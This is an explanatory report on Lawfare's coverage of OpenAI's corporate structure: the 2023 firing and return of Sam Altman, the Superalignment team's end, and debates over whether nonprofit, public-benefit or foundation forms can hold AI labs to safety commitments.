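# Lawfare's Coverage of the OpenAI Governance Crisis and Restructuring

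## Lawfare, OpenAI's structure and the legal forms in dispute

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still heads it. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 the charity's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, including a stated public benefit. Both events bear on whether a company's legal structure can hold an AI developer to its safety commitments when financial and competitive pressures work against them. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, has covered that question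 since the week Altman was fired.

Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer, and the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney started Lawfare as a blog in 2010, according to the Small Wars Journal profile *Lawfare*. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. By its own account, Lawfare is a nonprofit that writes for policymakers and practitioners and keeps everything free for other readers. Its podcasts include Lawfare Daily and Scaling Laws, a show on AI, law and policy made with the University of Texas School of Law. Kevin Frazier interviewed an OpenAI policy manager on Scaling Laws in *Values in AI* (2025). Frazier, who directs the Texas school's AI program, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, are both senior editors at Lawfare. Rozenshtein wrote or co-wrote three of the seven pieces in the table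 below. His co-authors have been Eugenia Lostri, another Lawfare editor, Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham, and Brett McDonnell, a corporate-law specialist at Minnesota. Peter Salib, a contributing editor according to the University of Houston's page *Peter N. Salib*, studies how law can reduce the risks of advanced AI, but he wrote none of the seven pieces.

The earliest of these Lawfare pieces is a podcast conversation, Schneider's *OpenAI Drama and US-China* (2023), which ran five days after the firing. A full article followed, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (2023). Lawfare published two more articles in October 2024, McDonnell and Rozenshtein's *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024) and Caputo's *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). OpenAI's plans for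 a public benefit corporation prompted Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) and, a week later, a Lawfare Daily episode, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues' *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (2025). The latest piece, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), is an interview with two New Yorker reporters.

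| Date | Piece | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Schneider | Podcast | The firing, AI safety and US–China regulation |
| 28 November 2023 | Lostri and colleagues | Article | The firing and industry self-regulation |
| 1 October 2024 | McDonnell and Rozenshtein | Article | Nonprofit and hybrid forms for AI labs |
| 28 October 2024 | Caputo | Article | Independence of public-interest teams inside labs |
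| 15 May 2025 | Frazier | Article | The plan for a PBC under nonprofit supervision |
| 22 May 2025 | Frazier and colleagues | Podcast | The same plan, with a critic and a corporate-law scholar |
| 14 April 2026 | Klonick and colleagues | Podcast | Altman's record and conduct |

### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders chose a charity because of Google, which in 2015 owned DeepMind, then the only major company openly trying to build AGI. Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman thought that a business answering to shareholders should not be the one to succeed. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, reproduces a message that Altman wrote in 2015. He wrote that the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" and the staff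 would get "startup-like compensation", which was already much of the later compromise.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors serve a purpose written into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, and in return the organisation gets benefits such as tax exemption. Frazier likens this to a contract between OpenAI and the states of California and Delaware. The terms of that contract are somewhat unsettled, as sources quote different wording. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes a certificate under which OpenAI funds and distributes AI technology that "will benefit the public". The open letter quotes a purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and a disclaimer of "the private gain of any person". The quotations presumably come from different versions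 of the certificate. Both put the public first, but only the second mentions AGI. Frazier adds that courts in both states may consult outside evidence in a dispute over a charity's purpose, so remarks by OpenAI's executives about what the mission requires could carry legal weight.

Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the open letter, told Frazier and colleagues that funding at that level had once seemed plausibly enough to stay at the cutting edge. It was too little because the most capable systems needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for. When OpenAI announced its new structure on 11 March 2019, it said it would need "billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019).

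Gad Weiss, a law and business fellow at New York University, explained on the same podcast why a charity has trouble raising such sums. Most startups fail, so their investors need the rare success to pay out enormously. Good engineers compare any offer with the shares they could get at another startup or a large technology company. A nonprofit cannot promise donors a financial return and has no ordinary equity to give staff.

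OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company, that could sell stakes to investors while the charity kept control. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, distinguishes this arrangement from an ordinary startup by the nonprofit parent's control, the caps on what investors and employees could earn, and the managers' legal duty to put safety before profit. The subsidiary was first a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, and later a limited liability company (LLC). McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that several other companies, including a holding company and a management company, sat between it and the charity. The charity's self-selecting board had the final say over all of them.

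The duty to put safety first came from the subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules. Under it, OpenAI's mission and the principles in its Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In the Charter, its working statement of the mission, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, and to start helping that project. Every investor and employee had to agree that the mission came before profit, a term OpenAI printed in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts.

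On its own, the operating agreement mostly protected managers from investors. An investor who had signed it would struggle to challenge them in court for giving up profit for safety, but nobody outside the company could use it to make them do so. In Hedley's account, OpenAI made the nonprofit the manager of the LLC, with exclusive authority over its operations, because the attorneys general could not enforce the agreement directly. They do have jurisdiction over a nonprofit, so the state could take its directors to court if they ran the subsidiary in a way that betrayed the mission.

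### The profit cap and Microsoft's licence

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times the money they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch noted at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap once it had returned $1 billion. If that investment produced $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it produced $400 million, 40 times the original investment, the nonprofit would get nothing.

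The cap of 100 times applied to first-round investors, though people often describe it as covering everyone. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main commercial partner that July, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was putting the cap at "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At nine times, the top of that range, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million.

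Whether the cap was a real constraint depends on how much one expects AGI to be worth. OpenAI predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and on that assumption nearly all the gains would go to the charity. In any ordinary startup outcome, the first-round cap would have no effect. As indirect evidence that the cap did limit returns, Hedley notes that by 2025 investors wanted it removed. This reasonably suggests that they saw some chance of exceeding their caps, but it doesn't show which investors saw that chance or how far they might exceed their caps.

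OpenAI's contract with Microsoft added one more safeguard to the structure. Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for commercialising any OpenAI technology "short of A.G.I." Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI could license its technology but had no obligation to. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would have no right to it. The nonprofit would decide what to do with the technology, and the open letter mentions subsidised access and a transfer to a government body as possibilities. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the end of Microsoft's commercial licence depended on a judgement about capability.

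Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, therefore stood to lose access just when the product became most valuable, which gave it a strong reason to seek new terms. Lostri and colleagues put its total commitment at more than $13 billion, largely in computing credits, with 75 percent of OpenAI's profits reportedly going to Microsoft until it had recovered its investment. The 2025 conversion removed the profit caps, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported. It also ended the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

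### Nonprofit, public benefit corporation, ordinary corporation

Much of the argument over OpenAI comes down to what changes when control passes from a charity to a company with shareholders. The default rules look like this:

| | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom directors must serve | The charitable purpose | A balance of shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Shareholders |
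| Who elects directors | Usually the existing directors | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Who can sue over a breach | The attorney general, or a director | Shareholders | Shareholders |

The duty is strict in a nonprofit, but typically only the directors and the state attorney general have standing, the legal right to bring a case. Delaware's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the official statement carried in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and California has it because the charity's assets are there. Musk, an early funder, brought his own claim for breach of charitable trust, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide the merits, Fortune (2026) reported.

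The strength of a charity's duty depends heavily on one public official in each state, the attorney general. Frazier doubts that attorneys general still have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a related weakness in the boards. Directors who choose their own successors, with no shareholders to vote them out or sue them, may drift from the mission through self-dealing, incompetence or misunderstanding, and few people can correct them.

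Charity law allows a nonprofit to become a business. Weiss said on the podcast that the directors are still running a charity when they make that decision, so the change has to serve the charitable purpose. Hedley gave the example of a group that set out to make good, cheap smartphones and incorporated as a nonprofit by mistake; converting would plainly help it make them. Another test is price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) cites the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s required more than $3.2 billion to go to charity. If price is the test, a large enough payment would settle the matter for OpenAI. But Hedley and his co-signatories hold that control over a leading AI company advances the mission more than any sum could, and on that view no payment is enough.

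An ordinary corporation is at the other end. Its shareholders elect the board and can sue it, and Delaware law expects directors to maximise shareholders' returns. But under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. A cautious board therefore has some room to spend money on safety, but no obligation to do so.

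The PBC falls between the two. Hedley said that a PBC may consider the public benefit but need not, beyond "some vague balancing". Delaware's statute is stricter on paper, requiring that a PBC "be managed in a manner that balances" the three interests, but enforcement is weak. Only shareholders, not the attorneys general, can sue over the balance, and Hedley knew of no case in which a PBC had been held to account for it. A suit would be hard to win because, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains, Delaware applies the business judgment rule to the balancing decision too. Some scholars conclude that the form adds almost nothing to an ordinary corporation whose directors already want to consider the public. It can protect those directors from shareholders but does very little to make other directors consider the public.

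The open letter goes further, arguing that if only shareholders can sue, and shareholders want returns, every lawsuit will shift the balance towards profit. This is persuasive for a PBC with ordinary investors. It is weaker where a charity is a large shareholder, because the charity has a duty to care about the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. A PBC's founders can also write stronger terms than the defaults. OpenAI's 2025 conversion did so in one area, requiring directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

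## The firing of Sam Altman and the case against self-regulation, 2023 to 2024

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned as OpenAI's president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

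Lostri and colleagues wrote that Microsoft first said it had known nothing of the plan, and then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, with Altman leading a new AI research division. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. Altman had his job back by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, leaving D'Angelo as the only one of the four still on it.

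### The "death knell" argument

Six days later Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma declared that AI self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" was a chimera. They thought that a clash had been inevitable since OpenAI began selling products. They traced the drift in its tax filings, which by 2018 no longer promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In 2020 a group of 11 employees led by Dario Amodei, unhappy with the move away from safety research, had left to found Anthropic. The article treats the firing as the next round of the same fight, between "boosters" who wanted to release powerful AI quickly and "doomers" who feared it. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

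1. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, and it used that right.
2. The decision did not hold, because OpenAI could not run without its staff and its main backer, and both sided with Altman.
3. A lab therefore cannot credibly commit to going slowly. Its directors may be sincere, but scientific and financial pressure will eventually defeat them.
4. If society wants AI companies to slow down, government has to make them.

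Lostri and colleagues added that the firing nearly backfired. Altman worked under at least some checks at OpenAI, whereas at Microsoft he would have had a large company's resources and every encouragement to release models quickly.

They also expected the episode to make caution harder for other labs. They had little doubt that researchers would prefer a secure job shipping products to a lab whose board might sacrifice the company for the mission, and they thought investors might follow. This prediction has held up poorly. By May 2026 Anthropic, the lab most closely associated with caution, was preparing a stock market listing that Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, expected to be among the largest ever. A reputation for caution evidently does not drive away talent or money, although that doesn't show whether Anthropic's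 board could win a fight like OpenAI's.

The case for government action rests partly on an analogy with cybersecurity. For decades, technology companies largely escaped liability for insecure products, and the US government relied on voluntary frameworks even when the harm was obvious. Lostri and colleagues say most observers consider this approach a failure, and they cite the Biden administration's National Cyber Strategy, which called for holding software makers more accountable. Companies underinvest in secure design because it slows a product down. Federal AI policy in late 2023 also consisted mostly of voluntary commitments and guidance, plus an executive order that placed some requirements on federal contractors.

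The analogy describes the incentives more accurately than it describes OpenAI's governance. Software companies could ignore voluntary frameworks without legal risk, but OpenAI's directors had binding legal control over the company, so their failure needs a different explanation.

Lostri and colleagues claim only that if society decides to regulate AI, it cannot leave the job to the industry. They do not recommend regulation, and they consider it plausible that rules would get in the way of AI's benefits. They also decline to say what the rules should contain.

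Lawfare also carried several podcasts on the affair that month. On the day Altman returned, Schneider and the writer Rohit Krishnan discussed the safety and US–China questions that had probably been raised with the board. *The “We’re Moving to Microsoft” Edition* (Anderson, Jurecic and colleagues, 2023), with Lostri as a guest, gave the "apparent grounds" for the firing as Altman taking safety too lightly. The summary of Stewart Baker's Cyberlaw Podcast, which Lawfare published and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rohrschach AI* (2023) carried on 28 November, lists four possible explanations, including a research breakthrough and Altman's "slippery ambition", and chooses none. It still counts "illusions about using corporate governance to engage in AI governance" among the losers. Baker's podcast thus reached much the same conclusion as the article without relying on any motive, which is useful because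 the article's claim about motive has held up least well.

### Why the board fired Altman

Lostri and colleagues admitted that details were sketchy, but they inferred from three things that the directors wanted a more cautious OpenAI. Toner had written a paper praising Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's. Several researchers had reportedly warned the board in a letter that an algorithmic advance known as Q* could bring AGI much closer. The board had also reportedly approached Amodei about becoming chief executive and merging the two companies.

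Toner rejected this reading within weeks. She told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Ortutay and O'Brien reported that, in video testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar testimony, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She listed lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

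The most detailed account comes from Sutskever, who testified under oath in October 2025. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, so a letter about Q* that arrived shortly before the firing cannot have turned him against Altman.

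Sutskever also confirmed that directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that weekend, though he did not know which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were more supportive, but the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The talks are weak evidence of why the board fired Altman, since they took place afterwards, when the board needed someone to run the company. Sutskever and Toner were also not obvious allies. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

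Some of what Altman allegedly misreported did concern safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an investigation by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Other complaints had little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn, for example, that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

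ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is another case where candour and safety overlap. Toner said in 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, another former director, that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

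A nonprofit board cannot supervise safety if it cannot believe the person who reports to it on safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, made this point about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. He said that if Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none, a board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe. But Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's side alleged, and Sutskever's evidence on them is thin. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's view on whether the model needed review. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had opposed one. He had heard the story from Murati and had not checked it.

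Altman denies the general charge, and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury did not have to decide whether to believe him because, as The Ringer explained, it was told to consider first whether Musk had sued in time. Some witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so not all of his interests conflicted with Altman's.

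Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for their 2026 New Yorker article on Altman. They told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of smaller episodes. Farrow said most of their sources felt they could not rely on what Altman told them. This agrees with Toner's account, but it is not independent confirmation because the reporters drew on the same memos. Overall, distrust is much the better explanation of the firing. The distrust mattered partly because of safety, but there is little sign that the directors fired Altman simply for moving too fast.

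### Whether a better board could have won

If the board fired Altman because it distrusted him, then the picture of cautious directors losing to commercial ones is mostly wrong, but the argument that formal power was not enough still holds. Any company's board would recognise dishonesty as a reason to fire a chief executive, whereas many investors and employees would reject "he is going too fast" outright. A board that could not sustain a firing for dishonesty would presumably find it harder to sustain one over speed.

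It is less clear that any board would have lost, because this one prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced" in such matters. His memo suggested several people the directors could speak to, but he did not recall any discussion of doing so. He had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", but more than nine in ten of them signed the letter.

The directors then refused to explain themselves. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told them to justify the firing or resign within 30 minutes, or the whole executive team would quit. Murati is the best evidence that an explanation could have mattered. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and she testified that Altman created "chaos" and was at times deceptive. But she also said she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a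 fuller justification because she feared OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". With better evidence and a public case, the board might have kept some of the executives, and perhaps some of the staff. It is hard to say whether that would have been enough against Microsoft's offer.

Farrow also faults the old board's strategy and its lack of transparency. He said Altman could complain to investors that the directors had fired him for vague reasons. In Farrow's view, Altman's return also helped to spread the idea that concern for safety no longer had a place in a race for AGI. The Lostri article raises a similar worry, that the industry would pay less attention to warnings after OpenAI's crisis.

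Even a skilled board would have faced other weaknesses in OpenAI's structure, which made directors independent of investors but did nothing to make them independent of the chief executive. Sutskever had waited to act until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several others left for unrelated reasons. For at least a year, then, he thought the board could not use its formal power to fire Altman.

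The board also had to decide whether to risk destroying the company. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with it. She later said that an OpenAI lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties as a director if she did not resign, because the firing might bring down the company. That argument was doubtful, because a charity's director owes her duty to the mission, not to the survival of a subsidiary. Sutskever sided with the executives. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no, and he testified that he signed the staff letter to try to save the company.

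This disagreement matters more for the theory than the board's clumsiness does. If directors believe the mission depends on OpenAI staying at the forefront of AI, anyone who can take the staff elsewhere has something close to a veto. Weiss later called this kind of power informal control. Only directors prepared to lose the company can resist such a threat, and donors, staff and partners have good reason to avoid a company run by directors like that.

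Staff can also use that power for safety. Farrow said that people at the highest levels of OpenAI had earlier entertained a plan to sell AGI to the highest international bidder, setting China, Russia and the United States against each other. Some employees threatened to quit over the plan, and it never went ahead. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas the company considered. If the threats helped to stop it, the employees checked management when the formal structure had not. The plan is presumably the "country plan" that Klonick and colleagues discussed in their Lawfare interview of April 2026, along with possible fraud, safety problems at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. Klonick closed by asking whether any of the legal issues could stop or correct OpenAI's course, which is much the same question as the one about the board in November 2023.

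One board's defeat cannot support the claim that AI companies have "no credible way" to commit to caution. Rozenshtein himself returned to the design of corporate structures in 2024. But the case for government action does not depend on that claim. OpenAI's staff could escape their board by moving to Microsoft, where a law binding both companies would still have applied to them. That is a good reason to prefer legislation for anything on which companies compete, whatever the directors' motives were.

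### The end of the Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human intentions and well-being, before anyone built a system too powerful to control. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who helped invent the training method that made language models useful for chat. This was OpenAI's most ambitious safety work, and the company pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to it, a serious promise because computing was its main expense. In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

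A week later, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the resignations were themselves evidence of how OpenAI now treated safety. OpenAI had the best models to study, strong colleagues and enormous resources, so it was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, and a good place from which to raise the alarm. Salib reasoned that people who sincerely held those worries would give all this up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. He counted Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had recently left the company's governance team, as further cases. Kokotajlo had said publicly that he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

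Salib considered several other explanations. One was that OpenAI had solved the problem, or had found that its systems would never be dangerous, and the team's leaders were clinging to obsolete jobs. He thought this implausible because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. Another was that people inside OpenAI had come to disagree in good faith about the risk. Even then, he wrote, it would be wildly irresponsible to close the team when the company had considered the danger existential ten months earlier and its chief scientist still did. The last was that OpenAI's talk of extinction had always been marketing. Salib replied that companies with dangerous products, such as cigarette makers, usually hide the danger instead of advertising it.

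The inference is weaker than it looks, mainly because OpenAI was not the only place to do this work. Leike went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) noted, and so was able to leave OpenAI without giving up on alignment. Sutskever's departure fits Salib's account even less well. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which he named Safe Superintelligence. He may have had other reasons, but a researcher's departure to pursue a new idea is weak evidence about his old employer's commitment to safety.

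Salib did not need to infer Leike's reasons, because Leike had stated them. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was the person best placed to know, though he was on one side of a dispute. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave similar evidence at the 2026 trial. She said that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that at the end of 2024 she learned it was dissolving her team too. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

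Salib's reading of the firing has held up better than his reading of the resignations. He wrote that the board had doubted whether Altman would candidly share safety-relevant information, which is close to what Toner and McCauley later said under oath. He had once thought the affair could be seen as ordinary corporate politics, but the resignations made him doubt that.

Leike's complaint shows that one of the two people the 20 percent pledge was meant to serve thought his team lacked the computing power it needed for crucial research. It does not establish how much the team received, because a team can run short even with a fifth of a company's supply. The pledge was a weaker safeguard than the board, because the directors had a legal power to use against Altman, while Leike's only evident recourse was to resign and say why.

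## Whether an unusual corporate form can protect safety

In October 2024, less than a year after he helped to write the "death knell" article, Rozenshtein wrote about corporate structure again, this time with Brett McDonnell. Their article is more optimistic than the earlier one about what structure can do, and more pessimistic about regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein begin with externalities, the effects, good or bad, that a company's decisions have on outsiders. A chatbot's bad health advice may hurt one person, while in the most extreme case a lab's mistake could threaten everybody, and its shareholders would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

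Governments usually handle externalities through regulation, but AI regulators know much less than the companies do, and the companies may end up steering them. A lab can also move its research to another country. Perhaps most seriously, governments might want AI for an arms race and would then have little reason to restrain it.

Ordinary corporations look no better, because their directors answer to shareholders. Companies also often pay directors in shares, as Anthropic pointed out when explaining its own structure in 2023. A nonprofit avoids this pressure, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that it may delay AI's benefits by being too cautious and short of money.

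Some Lawfare contributors think becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) does little on its own to protect safety, because a company can use its stated public benefit as a pretext. They see more promise in OpenAI's 2019 structure and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which change who chooses the directors. Directors who care about the company's purpose can apply it before making a decision, while a statement of purpose alone needs someone to enforce it, usually in court and after the decision.

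However, outsiders cannot easily remove such directors if they stray from their purpose. Cooperatives and mutual insurers avoid this problem by letting workers or customers elect the board, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that AI safety organisations could choose some of a lab's directors. Those directors would answer to the organisations that chose them, but the public would have no more say over those organisations than over the board.

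### Foundations that own companies

The main evidence that a self-selecting board can run a business well comes from Europe, especially Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control companies such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call this evidence "mixed but fairly positive". In most studies, these companies do as well financially as comparable ones, often with less risk. There is less evidence on whether they do more for society.

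In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) used accounting data from a sample of the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. This is surprising, because nobody on a foundation's board gets rich if the company does well. Managers have some influence over accounting figures, but stock returns on the Copenhagen exchange show a similar pattern. A bigger limitation is that the sample leaves out companies that failed or stayed small.

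Results also depend on how the foundation behaves. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Europe and the US, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs a climate of good governance. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that a company performed better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers. They suggest that this distance makes the board see the company roughly as an outside owner would.

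Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned firms were more labour-intensive than matched firms, which may mean that employees have more influence when no owner is pressing for profit. But employees are insiders, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a foundation would protect the public from a dangerous product.

The European record is a poor guide for AI labs, first because most of these foundations want their companies to make money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the American chocolate maker. A trust with about 80 percent of Hershey's votes uses its income from the company to support a school, and most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims also depend on cash from Novo Nordisk. Both rarely have to choose between mission and profit, whereas a board that exists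 to prevent catastrophe may have to stop a profitable product.

Foundation ownership also makes it harder to raise capital. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) lists "capital rationing" among the disadvantages of the form. A foundation that needs a large stake to keep control can't keep selling shares, and foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly. Slower growth may suit a brewer, but a frontier AI lab would soon fall behind. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its trust the right to elect directors without requiring it to own a large part of the company. The European studies show that boards without owners can be competent, but they don't test this arrangement.

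### Rival labs and the proposed remedies

McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a board that holds its lab to a cautious pace may achieve very little if Google or Microsoft continues at full speed, because a catastrophe caused by one lab would hurt everyone. They also expected ordinary companies to raise more money and to attract engineers, including some who worry about AI but want to work on the most advanced systems. A nonprofit lab could compete mainly by becoming more like its rivals.

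The prediction about money has not held up, since investors will evidently pay for shares in a lab whose board they do not control. When they wrote, OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion, one of the largest funding rounds in history. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic would keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing that November and a private sale alongside it.

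The prediction about behaviour has proved more accurate. Anthropic used to pause work on a model if it could be dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter quote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing for the listing that it would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The filing also presents using AI to build better AI as something Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals. This behaviour at a well-funded lab is close to what McDonnell and Rozenshtein feared.

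McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose combining regulation with corporate governance. A government could regulate well-governed labs more lightly, such as by giving them more freedom to design required safety tests. It could also prefer them for contracts, or set up a body to license valuable intellectual property only to labs with proper governance and safeguards. The most extreme version would let only companies with an approved structure develop AI, perhaps through a federal charter. They would also consider letting regulators appoint one or a few directors, but never a majority, so that the state has information and a voice without control.

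The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not appear to reduce a lab's obligations for any form of governance, including control by a charity or trust. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws as imposing duties such as publishing safety frameworks and, in Illinois, undergoing independent audits.

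McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that the greatest risk of unusual governance may be that it lulls regulators into "a false sense of security", and they say it is not yet clear whether the structures work. Lighter testing would therefore be risky, because a regulator would relax its scrutiny before knowing whether the board's oversight could replace it. Contracts and government-appointed directors are safer experiments, since neither requires the regulator to check less.

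Only the extreme version would have changed much in November 2023, because it would have required Microsoft to have a similar board. A government-appointed director at OpenAI would have faced the same staff letter as the other directors.

Rozenshtein's position changed less than the two titles suggest. In 2023, he and his co-authors treated the board's defeat as proof that a lab could not credibly restrain itself. By 2024, he thought structures like OpenAI's might still have merit, perhaps after some redesign, and that government could help them work. He still did not think a lab's structure was enough by itself.

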